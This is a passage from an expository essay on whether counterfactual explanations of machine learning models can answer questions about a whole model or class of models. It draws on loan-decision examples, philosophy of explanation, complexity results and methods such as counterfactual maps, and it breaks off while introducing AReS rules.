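# Can counterfactuals answer questions about a whole machine learning model?

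## What a counterfactual explanation says and what a question about a whole model asks

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as the entries on a loan application, and returns an output, such as approval or refusal. Modern models can contain millions of interacting numbers, and reading them rarely reveals why an application was refused. Explainable AI is the field that looks for other ways to explain a model's outputs. One of its best-known tools is the counterfactual explanation, which states that a model's output would have been different if some specified thing had been different. By default, that thing is a feature of one input, such as the applicant's income.

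A counterfactual explanation answers a local question, which is about a model's output on one input. Many of the questions people have about models are global, meaning they concern a whole model or a class of models. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a lender's model treats part-time workers worse than full-time workers, and the lender's engineers may want to know what in the training made it do so. Counterfactual explanations were developed for cases like that of a single refused applicant, and they are still defined in terms of one input. Counterfactuals nevertheless seem a natural way to answer global questions, since we can ask "what if it had been otherwise?" about a dataset as well as a salary.

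### One refused applicant

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the form that most later work follows. They wanted a company to be able to explain an automated decision to the person affected without revealing how the system works. In their example, a lender refuses someone whose annual income is £30,000 and explains that they would have been offered the loan with an income of £45,000. In general, the explanation gives the actual values of some variables, a set of alternative values, and the output the model would have returned with those alternatives and every other variable unchanged. The alternative should also be as close to the facts as possible. That requirement comes from philosophy. David Lewis held in 1973 that "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the closest possible world in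 which A holds, and for a loan model the possible worlds are the different ways the application form could be filled in.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, puts the definition in symbols. Let f be the model, x the actual input, and d a measure of how far apart two inputs are. A counterfactual to x is the input x′ that makes

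d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

An applicant usually wants a particular outcome y′, in which case the condition becomes f(x′) = y′. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, imagine an applicant called Alice who could get her mortgage by earning $10,000 more, by taking a master's degree, or by some combination of the two. If two of these options tie for the smallest change, the closest x′ is not unique and both are correct counterfactuals. A raise of $50,000 would also get her approved, but it is a larger change than she needs.

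"Further away" depends entirely on d. Pounds of income and years in a job come in different units, and somebody has to choose an exchange rate between them. Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, which the dataset codes as white or black. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average predicted grade, and they asked it with three distance measures. These are the results for one black student whose predicted grade was below average:

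| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (actual record) | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The network is the same throughout. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so without scaling a jump of two grade points counts as a small step, and the search returns a grade average outside the expected range. (For another student it returned −1.6.) The measure that Wachter and colleagues suggest as a sensible starting point is the one in the last row:

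d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here k runs over the features, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between the feature's values in a dataset and their median. Summing absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps explanations short. Because MADₖ is calculated from many other people's records, even an explanation for one student depends on who is in the dataset. Freiesleben treats how to choose the right distance for a given use as an open problem.

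The student's race changes in every row, and Wachter and colleagues take this as evidence that the network's treatment of her depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race is irrelevant to the network. The same network yielded such counterfactuals for white students, although race plainly affects its predictions. A counterfactual identifies some of the features an output depends on and gives no information about the rest. Although they proposed the method, Wachter and colleagues concluded that large-scale statistical analysis would probably be better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. Their conclusion counts against generalising from one explanation, but it leaves open what one could learn from a large, well-chosen set of them.

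A counterfactual explanation can also be true of a model but fail as advice because circumstances change. Freiesleben describes an applicant who learns that she would have got her loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. By the time she has managed both, she may be five years older, and the bank may refuse her because of her age or because it now uses a different algorithm. Verma and colleagues note that using such an explanation as advice assumes the model will not change.

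### Where a trained model comes from

Wachter and colleagues set out the making of a model and the explaining of one as two closely related searches. In training, the computer looks for the weights w, the adjustable numbers inside the model, that minimise

ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ(w)

over the training examples. The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction for example xᵢ falls from its known answer yᵢ, and ρ is a penalty on the weights themselves. To find a counterfactual, the computer then keeps w as it is and looks for the input x′ that minimises

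λ(f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

raising the number λ step by step until the output comes close enough to the target y′. Training holds the examples fixed and varies the weights, while explaining holds the weights fixed and varies the input. Many global questions are about the things that the search for a counterfactual holds fixed, so it helps to have a notation for where the weights came from:

f = T(A, D, s)

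The architecture A is the form of the function before training sets its weights. For the law school model, it was a network with two hidden layers of 20 units each and 941 weights in all. The training data D are the examples, which for a lender would be past applications and their outcomes. The training procedure T consists of the loss, the method of minimising it, and settings such as how long to run. Freiesleben lists much the same ingredients in his definition of a learning algorithm. The seed s is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Architecture, data and procedure make up the training recipe, and running one recipe with two seeds generally gives two somewhat different models.

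The recipe matters for explanation because people directly choose so little of a model's behaviour. Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, points out that developers often choose an architecture by trial and error and that an automatic fitting process then sets the parameter values. If a loan model rejects part-time workers more often than their finances warrant, perhaps nobody chose that behaviour. Asking why the model does this means asking about A, D, T or s.

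### Three kinds of global question

Suppose the regulator asks which refused applicants would have to change their applications the most to be approved. This is a fixed-model question, because the model f stays the same while the input varies, as in Wachter's definition, but across many people. One could find the nearest approved application for each refused applicant, record the distance, and compare the distances for part-time and full-time workers.

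The comparison needs a reference population, which is the set or distribution of inputs that a claim about a model covers. Last year's applicants are one such population and all the adults in the country are another. Part-time workers could face a higher standard among the applicants but not among all adults, because the part-time workers who apply for loans may differ from those who don't. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use the broadest population, every possible combination of feature values. On one of their definitions, a set of feature values is a global reason for an output only if every possible input that gets that output has all of those values. Few models will have many reasons that strict, and the definition counts an application that no one would ever submit as much as a common one. Meng, Liu and colleagues call an explanation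 that covers a specific group, rather than one input or the whole model, a "cohort explanation".

A different question, a training question, is whether the model would penalise part-time workers had the bank trained it on other records. Answering it means replacing D with another dataset D′ and comparing T(A, D, s) with T(A, D′, s), while keeping the architecture, the procedure, the reference population and the measure of the penalty the same. (One can also vary A or T and keep D.) Querying the existing model f cannot settle the question, because the answer also depends on the recipe that produced f. Two banks could use different recipes and still get functions that agree on every input. Every counterfactual explanation of one model would then also be correct for the other, yet dropping the same thousand records might remove the penalty at one bank and leave it in place at the other.

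The regulator may also ask whether models of this kind generally penalise part-time workers. This is a class question, in which the model itself varies. The class might be every model that one training recipe produces with different random seeds, or every credit model now in use. Answering the question for one class does not answer it for the other.

| Kind of question | Loan example | What varies | What stays fixed |
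|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-model | Whom does this model make work hardest for approval? | The inputs | The trained model f |
| Training | Would it penalise part-time workers had the bank trained it on other records? | One part of the recipe | The rest of the recipe, the reference population, the measure |
| Class | Do models of this kind penalise part-time workers? | The model, within a stated class | The reference population, the measure |

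Most counterfactual methods explain a single data point, and writers on the subject commonly describe them that way. Freiesleben's dissertation classes them as local techniques, and Amgoud and Cooper observe that the vast majority of existing work is local. But methods for whole populations have existed at least since 2020, when Rawal and Lakkaraju, in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, built small sets of rules that summarise which changes would reverse refusals across a population. *GLOBE-CE* (2023) looks for one direction of change that a whole group can follow, each member as far as necessary. Amgoud and Cooper count only one notable contribution on global counterfactuals, and it is neither of these. Both methods cover more inputs, but they still take the trained model as given and don't vary how it was trained.

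### Searching for a change and estimating its effect

Researchers in other sciences have for decades asked a different form of counterfactual question, about whole populations. They use causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions such as a drug or an advertising campaign. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares causal inference with explainable AI and defines a counterfactual in both as an IF–THEN statement whose IF part is untrue or unrealised. Explainable AI fixes the THEN, such as an approved loan, and searches for an IF that would bring it about, whereas causal inference fixes the IF and estimates the THEN. In the paper's hiring example, causal inference estimates whether race affects the probability of an interview, while explainable AI shows a rejected candidate that a CV mentioning Python and AI would have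 got one.

The THEN that causal inference estimates is usually an average, for a reason that has nothing to do with taste. A patient either takes the drug or does not, and nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment doing both. Since one of the two outcomes is always missing, researchers compare groups. The quantity they are after is the average effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Y(1) is the outcome for one unit, here a patient, with the change, Y(0) is the outcome for the same unit without it, and E is the mean over a population. Averaging only over people with certain characteristics gives the average effect for that subgroup. Estimating the population or subgroup effect by comparing people who received the change with people who didn't requires assumptions. One assumption is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who received the change does not depend on how each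 person would have fared with or without it.

With a fixed model, the missing outcome can be computed. Shmueli and colleagues note that counterfactual methods assume a given, deterministic model, so anyone with access can run it on the same application marked first "part-time" and then "full-time". Some global methods summarise such results by averaging them. The partial dependence plot, which Freiesleben's dissertation describes, sets one feature to the same value for everybody, leaves the other features as they were, and reports the mean prediction. The difference between two points on the plot is the average effect of that feature on the model's output. The dissertation warns that the procedure relies on artificial data points, which make it hard to interpret. For example, marking a part-time worker as full-time leaves her recorded hours and pay unchanged, although both would change if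 she really went full-time.

An average also leaves out what a refused applicant most wants to know, which is what would have got them a loan. Suppose that among 1,000 applicants, changing the entry from part-time to full-time turns 80 refusals into approvals and 30 approvals into refusals. The average effect, a rise of five percentage points in the approval rate, is a fair answer to "how much does this model favour full-time work?", but it hides the 30 people harmed by the change. Searching for the nearest x′ gives each person a route to approval but no estimate of how much employment status matters overall.

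The two forms can mix. To answer "Whom does this model make work hardest?", one fixes an outcome, searches person by person, and then averages the distances. A question about training normally has the causal form, because the change is specified first (these other records) and one wants to estimate the outcome. It could also take the search form, as in "What is the smallest change to the training records that would have removed the penalty?"

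Training questions also bring back the missing outcome. The bank has the model it trained and lacks the one it would have trained on D′. It is better placed than a doctor, since it can train the second model too if it has the records and can pay for the computing. Because the seed makes each run partly a matter of luck, what it then needs is again an average effect, this time over seeds:

E[m(T(A, D′, s)) − m(T(A, D, s))]

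where m is the measured behaviour, such as the gap in approval rates between full-time and part-time workers in the reference population. An outsider who can only compare the models that different banks already run is closer to the doctor's position. Banks with different records tend to differ in their architectures, their procedures and their customers as well, and a gap between their models could come from any of these.

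## Philosophical arguments and formal results

Any counterfactual answer about a model, whether it varies the application form or the training records, relies on the idea that "had this been different, the output would have been different" can explain something. Some philosophers of science doubt that such a statement explains much by itself, even about one refused applicant. If they are right, thousands of such statements may not explain a whole model. Computer scientists have defined what a counterfactual explanation of a whole classifier could be, and have proved when one exists and how hard it is to find.

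### Cases and generalisations

The theory of explanation that once dominated the philosophy of science did not use counterfactuals. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. In a well-known counterexample, a man regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so we can deduce that he will not. But the pills are irrelevant, and the deduction leaves out the fact that he would not have become pregnant without them either.

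James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) makes this kind of information part of the theory. For Woodward, an explanation of why a variable Y has the value y consists of a generalisation G that relates Y to another variable X, together with the statement that X has the value x. G must be at least approximately true, and it must correctly give a different result for some other value x′:

G(x) = y and G(x′) = y′, with y′ ≠ y.

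The change from x to x′ must be an intervention, meaning a change to X that can affect Y only through X. An explanation based on such interventions answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The man's pills don't explain the outcome because no change to his pill-taking would alter it.

Intervening on a model's input is easy because one only has to enter a different value. A counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed gives the original input x, the changed input x′, and the corresponding outputs y and y′, but it does not give G.

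White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, consider this a serious omission. In their example, a bank's model refuses a loan to Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000, but would have approved it if he had earned $35,000. He learns that income matters, but not whether the model's score rises steadily with income or stays flat until his income reaches $35,000. He also can't tell whether $34,000 would be enough if he enrolled on an MBA, or how much income matters compared with his age. White and d'Avila Garcez regard such explanations as shallow at best, and ask readers to imagine physicists offering lists of counterfactual cases instead of equations.

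Their own method, CLEAR, varies a person's features at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a regression equation to the results for inputs similar to that person's. It then compares the equation with counterfactual cases taken from the model. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. Changing the person's marital status to "married" raised the probability to 0.57. The equation had predicted 0.61, an error of 0.04.

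An equation like this generalises, but only to cases close to that of one person. White and d'Avila Garcez use local explanations because many models are too complex for a global one. Their objection to isolated cases therefore applies at least as strongly to questions about a whole model, but their remedy does not extend to those questions.

Mr Jones's counterfactual may seem more informative than it is because most people already have a rule in mind, that lenders prefer higher incomes. Experiments suggest that people often supply the wrong rule. With less familiar patterns, no rule comes to mind. One image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified the same photograph correctly when the shovel was red or blue. This counterfactual is true and the change is fairly small, but it doesn't show whether the classifier treats any large patch of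 yellow as a banana, or only yellow things of a certain shape, or whether the mistake is specific to that picture.

Some generalisations would explain the classifier's mistake better than others. "The image is mostly yellow" would cover many other photographs, while "these particular pixels are yellow" covers hardly any. But a more abstract generalisation isn't always better. "The image contains something that this classifier takes for a banana" covers every case but doesn't explain why the classifier makes the mistake.

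A table that lists the model's output for every possible input is the other extreme. For a form with 20 yes/no entries, it would have 1,048,576 rows. The table is a perfectly accurate generalisation and covers every what-if question about the form, but few people would call it an explanation. The number of counterfactuals an account covers therefore can't be the only measure of how well it explains.

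### What one counterfactual can establish

Woodward sets weaker requirements for a cause than for an explanation, which partly defends counterfactual explanations. He counts X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while the other variables in the set stayed fixed. By that definition, Mr Jones's income is a cause of his refusal.

Many counterfactuals change several features at once. To reverse a refusal, an applicant might need both £2,000 more income and another year in her job. Neither change is enough alone, so neither feature is a cause of the refusal by itself. But the definition leaves the choice of variables open, so one can treat income and time in the job as a single variable whose values are pairs of numbers. Changing the pair reverses the decision, so the pair is a cause and each feature is part of a cause. On this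 reasoning, every correct counterfactual explanation identifies at least one cause, however many features it changes.

An approximate search could return a counterfactual that changes eighteen irrelevant features along with two that matter, and the group of twenty would still pass the test. An exact search cannot do this if it uses a distance that adds up the changes to each feature, such as the one Wachter and colleagues suggest. If the decision still flipped without one of the changes, the input without that change would be closer to the original, and the search would have returned it instead.

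The defence also does not remove the limitation that the law school network illustrated. A counterfactual can leave out features that matter, because the search returns only the nearest change that reverses the decision. A lender could choose a distance measure that treats any change of race as very large, and race would then appear in an explanation only when nothing else could reverse the decision. Excluding features that people cannot change keeps the advice practical, but it can also hide race.

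Compiling a complete list of causes would require testing every group of features with every combination of values, however extreme. Twenty features form 1,048,575 groups. Applicants could receive a complete list for contesting a decision and a few nearby counterfactuals for acting on it, but it is uncertain whether a computer could produce the complete list for a realistic model.

How much counterfactuals can establish about a whole model depends on the question. Two applications that differ only in race but get different decisions are enough to show that a model sometimes decides on race, so a single local counterfactual can answer that global question. Showing that the model never does so requires either a proof or a search of every possible application. Measuring how often race makes a difference requires counting cases in a reference population. White and d'Avila Garcez's objection does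 not undermine the claim that the model sometimes decides on race, but it is a strong objection to estimating how much race matters from a few cases.

### Contrasts between models and between datasets

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, observes that a question about a model's output can have several contrasts. A refused loan applicant who asks "why?" may want to know why this model refused her when it approves other applications. She may also want to know why the lender used this model rather than another that would have approved her. Räz sees no limit in principle to the parts of machine learning that one can question this way, including the data, the training method and the decision to use a machine at all.

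The choice of contrast matters because it excludes some answers. Advice to earn more treats the lender's model as given, but the applicant may object to the model itself. Räz describes a lender whose opaque model performs no better than an interpretable one. That alone could be a reason to challenge its decisions, but no counterfactual about the applicant's income would reveal it.

Woodward's account of causation applies to contrasts between datasets as it stands. Let X be the training data and Y the measured behaviour, such as the gap in approval rates. The intervention is to retrain on other data and keep the rest of the recipe unchanged. Woodward also counts X as a cause even if changing it alters only the probabilities of Y's values. This suits training, because the outcome depends partly on the seed.

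The objection to isolated cases also applies here. If a bank removes 1,000 records, retrains with many seeds, and finds that the penalty for part-time work disappears, those records helped cause the penalty. The bank still doesn't know whether removing 500 would have been enough, whether the penalty shrinks gradually as it removes more records, or whether the same records would matter with another architecture. Mr Jones was left with the same sort of questions, but here each answer requires another round of training.

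Räz also notes that someone who knows all of a model's input–output pairs can deduce every counterfactual about its inputs, and so doesn't need counterfactual explanations. Other people need them because most models are too complex to take in whole. Conversely, someone who knows what the output for a single application would have been with every other combination of entries knows all the input–output pairs. In principle, then, a large enough collection of local counterfactuals can answer every fixed-model question that concerns only outputs. It can't answer training questions, as the case of the two banks with identical models showed.

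Räz argues that a complete history of an output, covering the model, the training process, the data, and how each of them came about, would not be an explanation because nobody could grasp it. An explanation has to leave out or average some facts, which makes it less accurate. For example, averaging the effect of a change in the data over many seeds leaves out whatever was peculiar to each run. Asking a contrastive question also makes the history manageable. If the question is why the model trained on D penalises part-time workers more than a model trained on D′ would have done, the relevant part of the history is what follows from the difference between D and D′.

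Even a good set of such comparisons would not answer some questions. Many deep neural networks have so many parameters, relative to the size of their training sets, that one would expect them to overfit, memorising their examples and failing on anything new. Yet many of them do well on new images and text. Räz (2024) found several promising proposals for why this happens but no satisfactory answer. The question involves a contrast, since it asks why the networks perform well rather than overfit. But it concerns a pattern across many architectures, datasets and kinds of data, which no comparison of two particular networks could explain. Räz suggests that the answer will be statistical, possibly with some facts about the kinds of data on which deep networks work well.

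Existing theorems cover simpler cases. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that some networks with one hidden layer and only linear units will not get stuck in a poor solution when trained on certain kinds of data. Such a theorem entails a counterfactual about every network it covers, without anyone having to train one. Räz calls results of this kind "how-possibly" explanations, because it isn't clear whether the same reasons apply to the networks people use in practice. Retraining experiments could help to find out by testing whether realistic networks behave as the theory predicts for simple ones.

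A more modest kind of generalisation describes one mechanism that operates in many models. Some image classifiers have recognised the tench, a freshwater fish, by the human fingers in the picture, because anglers are often photographed holding the fish. One explanation is that these classifiers are sensitive to fingers. A broader explanation is that when an irrelevant feature correlates closely with the right answer in the training data, relying on that feature is often the easiest way for training to reduce errors. It also fits a hiring model that rejects women for engineering jobs after training on the records of a mostly male workforce.

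On Woodward's account, the broader explanation is better because it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It implies that adding photographs of tench in the water should weaken the classifier's reliance on fingers. It helps answer both training questions and class questions, whereas a set of rules fitted to one classifier's outputs helps answer neither. But it doesn't specify how close the association has to be, or which architectures and training procedures it applies to. Covering more models is an advantage only if they are of a relevant kind, and there is no agreed test for that.

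### Reasons that hold for every possible input

For a fixed model, one can make the demand for a generalisation exact. Amgoud and Cooper treat an explainer as a function that takes a classifier κ and an input x and returns sets of feature values. They state nine properties, or axioms, that one might want an explainer to have, and they prove which of these can go together. Their main result about global explanations involves three of them:

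- **Success:** the explainer returns at least one explanation for every input to every classifier.
- **Non-Triviality:** it never returns the empty set as an explanation.
- **Coreness:** an explanation contains only feature values that all inputs in the same class share.

Amgoud and Cooper call the strict global reasons described earlier "global necessary reasons". A non-empty set E of feature values is one for a class c when, for every possible input y,

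if y does not contain all of E, then κ(y) ≠ c.

To find them, one can list the members of a class and look for the values that they all share. Amgoud and Cooper's example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the weather and the friend's favourite activity. It has nine possible inputs:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hot** | beach | beach | beach |
| **Mild** | mountain | cinema | cinema |
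| **Freezing** | cinema | cinema | mountain |

The three beach inputs share only hot weather, so "hot" is the one global necessary reason for the beach. If it isn't hot, the classifier never outputs the beach. It outputs the mountain on mild days with a friend who likes climbing and on freezing days with a friend who likes skiing. Those two inputs have no value in common, so the mountain has no global necessary reason. The cinema has none either, because its inputs include mild weather with a friend who likes skiing and freezing weather with a friend who likes climbing.

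The mountain example shows that Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness cannot all hold. Suppose an explainer has to explain why the classifier chose the mountain. Success requires it to return a set of feature values, and Coreness requires that set to contain only values that all mountain inputs share. They share none, so the set is empty, which Non-Triviality rules out.

The theorem is about explainers that must work for every classifier, so a particular classifier might still have a global necessary reason for each of its classes. With only two classes, however, the definition makes this very rare. Suppose that every approved loan application has the value v for feature F, and every refused one has the value w for feature G. If F and G were different features, an application could have neither value, and the model could neither approve nor refuse it. So F and G are the same feature. Any application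 without v is refused and must therefore have w, so v and w are the only values the feature can take. The model approves everyone with v and refuses everyone with w. A lender's model therefore has global necessary reasons for both approval and refusal only if it decides every case on a single yes/no feature. A model can much more easily have a global necessary reason for one class. For example, if it never approves a bankrupt applicant, then not being bankrupt is a global necessary reason for approval.

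All of this assumes that every combination of feature values counts. If we consider only hot and freezing days in the example, the mountain has one input left, so "freezing" and "skiing" are both necessary reasons for it. The two remaining cinema inputs are both freezing, so "freezing" is a necessary reason for the cinema. All three classes then have a global necessary reason, although the classifier is the same.

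Amgoud and Cooper also define a global sufficient reason against a class c as a set E of feature values such that every possible input containing E gets some class other than c. In the table, the "hot" row and the "reading" column contain no mountain, so "hot" and "reading" are each a global sufficient reason against the mountain. Every other row and column contains a mountain, so no other single value is sufficient. Two other inputs don't lead to the mountain, mild weather with skiing and freezing weather with climbing, and each of these pairs is a global sufficient reason against it. These four reasons cover all seven inputs that don't lead to the mountain. Amgoud and Cooper list nine reasons because they include five complete inputs that only add a second value to "hot" or "reading".

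Global sufficient reasons always exist, since any complete input from another class is one, but this guarantee can be of little use. For example, a classifier with 20 yes/no features might return one class when the number of yeses is odd and another when it is even. Changing any single answer changes the class, so a set of values that leaves even one answer open is compatible with both classes. Only complete inputs can therefore be sufficient reasons, and there are 524,288 of them against each class, even though the classifier's rule is short. Amgoud and Cooper's explanations are sets of feature values, and "an odd number of yeses" isn't one, so a model without any short global reason in their sense may still have a short generalisation in Woodward's.

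The table also shows how a true local counterfactual can mislead about the whole classifier. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the classifier chooses the cinema, but it would have chosen the mountain if the friend had preferred skiing. On a mild day, however, it chooses the cinema even with a friend who likes skiing. "Skiing" is therefore not a global sufficient reason against the cinema, while "hot" is. Amgoud and Cooper prove that nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce local explanations like the one about skiing.

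A single exception among millions of inputs disqualifies a global reason of either type. Practical methods for summarising models allow exceptions, and report how many inputs in a group would get a different prediction after a given change.

### The difficulty of finding an exact answer

Anyone with access to a model can check a local counterfactual by running the model on the changed input. Checking a global reason requires ruling out exceptions across all inputs. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this problem is co-NP-complete for both types of global reason when the classifier is a known logical formula over yes/no features. Once found, a single exception quickly proves that a proposed reason fails, but no known method always confirms a correct reason in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

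Finding a global reason is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. But Amgoud and Cooper show that, for a model with n features, an algorithm can find a global reason or establish that there is none with at most n calls to a SAT solver. A SAT solver is a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, and the best ones handle many large formulas well.

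Finding the nearest local counterfactual is often computationally hard too. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys the known results by type of model. The search takes polynomial time for a single decision tree or for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. It is NP-complete for neural networks made of ReLU units, a common type that replaces negative values with zero, and NP-hard for every kind of ensemble in the survey. The survey's only result on global counterfactuals is that finding them is NP-hard for graph neural networks.

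Artelt and colleagues prove that even a nearly optimal counterfactual is hard to guarantee. They consider a search like Wachter and colleagues', which minimises a weighted sum of the output's distance from the target and a penalty for changing the input. If all inputs are yes/no and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponential factor, 2^p(n), of the best possible one, where n is the size of the model and p can be any polynomial. The result holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, for models that average many decision trees, and for nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar training examples. The proofs show that an algorithm with such a guarantee would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas.

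These results concern the worst case. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods often produce useful explanations, and they call for more work on average performance. Their new theorems also don't cover continuous inputs, such as an exact income.

A refused loan applicant loses little if a counterfactual slightly overstates the minimum change she needs to make. Such errors matter more when comparing groups. If the search overshoots the minimum by 10% for full-time workers and by 40% for part-time workers, the model will seem to require larger changes from part-time workers, even if the true minimum is the same for both groups.

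### Counterfactual maps

*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) presents an exact method that removes this source of error for tree ensembles, an important family of models that combine the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree splits the inputs at thresholds, such as an income of £40,000. Together, the thresholds of all the trees divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and the ensemble gives the same output everywhere inside a box. One box might contain all applicants who earn between £40,000 and £60,000 and have spent between two and ten years in their job.

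To get from an input x into a box, one has to change feature k by

δₖ = max(0, aₖ − xₖ, xₖ − bₖ),

where aₖ and bₖ are the box's lower and upper limits for that feature. An applicant with £35,000 and one year in her job is £5,000 and one year short of the box just described. With five years in the job, she would be short only of the £5,000. Combining the δₖ, with weights if necessary, gives the distance to the box. The best counterfactual is the closest point of the nearest box that has the desired output, and a counterfactual map is the function that assigns to every possible input its nearest such box.

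The method converts the trained ensemble into an equivalent set of boxes. It then arranges the boxes for each output in a search tree, where larger boxes enclose groups of smaller ones. The search can skip everything inside an enclosing box if the closest part of that box is further from the input than the best box found so far. Khouna and colleagues prove that the search always returns a nearest counterfactual.

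They tested the method on random forests, a common type of tree ensemble, with 100 trees of depth five. The comparison was with OCEAN, an earlier exact method that solves a new optimisation problem for every input. The times are in seconds:

| Dataset | Maps: preparation | Maps: 1,000 counterfactuals | OCEAN: preparation | OCEAN: 1,000 counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 556.7 | 45.2 | 3.0 | 1,142.9 |
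| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 618.7 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 0.9 | 17.6 | 5.9 | 1,273.0 |
| Diabetes | 467.5 | 32.1 | 13.9 | 42,983.2 |
| Seeds | 120.1 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 5,068.6 |

On the diabetes data, the new method took just over eight minutes in total and OCEAN took about twelve hours. The approximate methods in the same tests show how large search errors can be. With one, the average distance on the seeds data was 4.8 times the optimum. Another found no counterfactual for 41% to 93% of inputs, depending on the dataset, although one always existed. Khouna and colleagues warn that uneven errors like these can make explanations unfair to some people.

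The method's speed is consistent with the hardness results, because the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the depth of the trees in the worst case. Converting the ensemble into boxes still limits the method on large models. Most of the work now happens once, before the first question, so the method is worthwhile when there are many questions about the same model, as there usually are with a fixed-model question. With a map of a lender's model, a regulator could compare the distances to approval for part-time and full-time workers without any search error.

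Khouna and colleagues describe a counterfactual map as a form of global explanation. The map contains the answer for every possible input, but so does the table with a million rows. A person can look up answers in a map with thousands of boxes without being able to understand it as a whole, and by Räz's standard such a map would not be an explanation until somebody summarised it.

All of these results take the classifier as given. In Amgoud and Cooper's framework, κ is part of the question, and a counterfactual map starts from a forest that someone has already trained. The nearest thing to an exception is the robust counterfactual, which Artelt and colleagues include in their survey. There, the aim is to find the x′ that minimises

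θ(x′), subject to h′(x′) = y′ for every h′ in ΔH(h),

where θ(x′) is the cost of changing the input to x′ and ΔH(h) is a set of plausible variants of the model h. A solution is a change that would get one applicant her loan under every model in the set, so it answers a class question about a single input. Finding one is NP-hard for ReLU networks. But somebody has to specify the variants first, and nothing in the formula connects them to training data or a training procedure. If the bank dropped 1,000 records and retrained its forest, the thresholds could shift and the boxes with them, and it would have to build a new map.

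## Experiments that change the inputs of a fixed model

Anyone who can run a model can change its inputs and record how its outputs change. When the question is about a fixed model, the difficulty is interpreting thousands of these results. One approach is to search for a few changes that would reverse the output for most of a group. Another is to choose a change in advance, such as marking every applicant as a full-time worker, and measure its average effect.

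### Five refused applicants

Suppose a lender's model has refused five people, who would need £1,000, £2,000, £3,000, £8,000 and £20,000 more income to get their loans, and that extra income never counts against anyone. The rule "earn £3,000 more" would get three of them approved, so its coverage is 60%. The rule "earn £20,000 more" covers everyone, but the first applicant would have to find twenty times as much as she needs. There are compromises between the two:

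| Summary of the changes | Coverage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone earns £3,000 more | 60% | £3,000 |
| Everyone earns £20,000 more | 100% | £20,000 |
| Each person takes the cheaper of those two rules that works | 100% | £9,800 |
| Each person earns exactly as much more as they need | 100% | £6,800 |

As is usual, the averages include only people who would get their loans, so a poor rule can have a low average cost. "Earn £1,000 more" has an average cost of £1,000, but it would leave four of the five people without a loan.

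Coverage also depends on the reference population. Suppose two branches use this same model and each has refused 100 people. At the first branch, 30 people need each of the three smaller raises and five need each of the two larger ones, so the £3,000 rule covers 90%. At the second, ten people need each of the smaller raises and 35 need each of the larger ones, so the same rule covers 30%. The average raise needed is £3,200 at the first branch and £10,400 at the second. An auditor might conclude that the model is harsher on the second branch's customers, although it applies the same standard to both.

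The makeup of the population can even reverse a comparison between groups. To test *GLOBE-CE*, researchers built a small decision tree in which one requirement was harder for women to meet than for men, with a difficulty of 3 for women and 2 for men. But 90% of the refused women already met that requirement and lacked only healthcare, which had a difficulty of 1. Among the refused men, 90% had healthcare but still had to meet the harder requirement. Approval was therefore harder on average for the refused men, even though the tree was biased against women.

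### If-then rules

Rawal and Lakkaraju's method, AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), describes the changes with three-part rules. The first part picks out a subgroup, the second describes people's current situation, and the third gives the change. For example, a rule might be "If sex is male: if salary is below $50,000, then raise it above $50,000."

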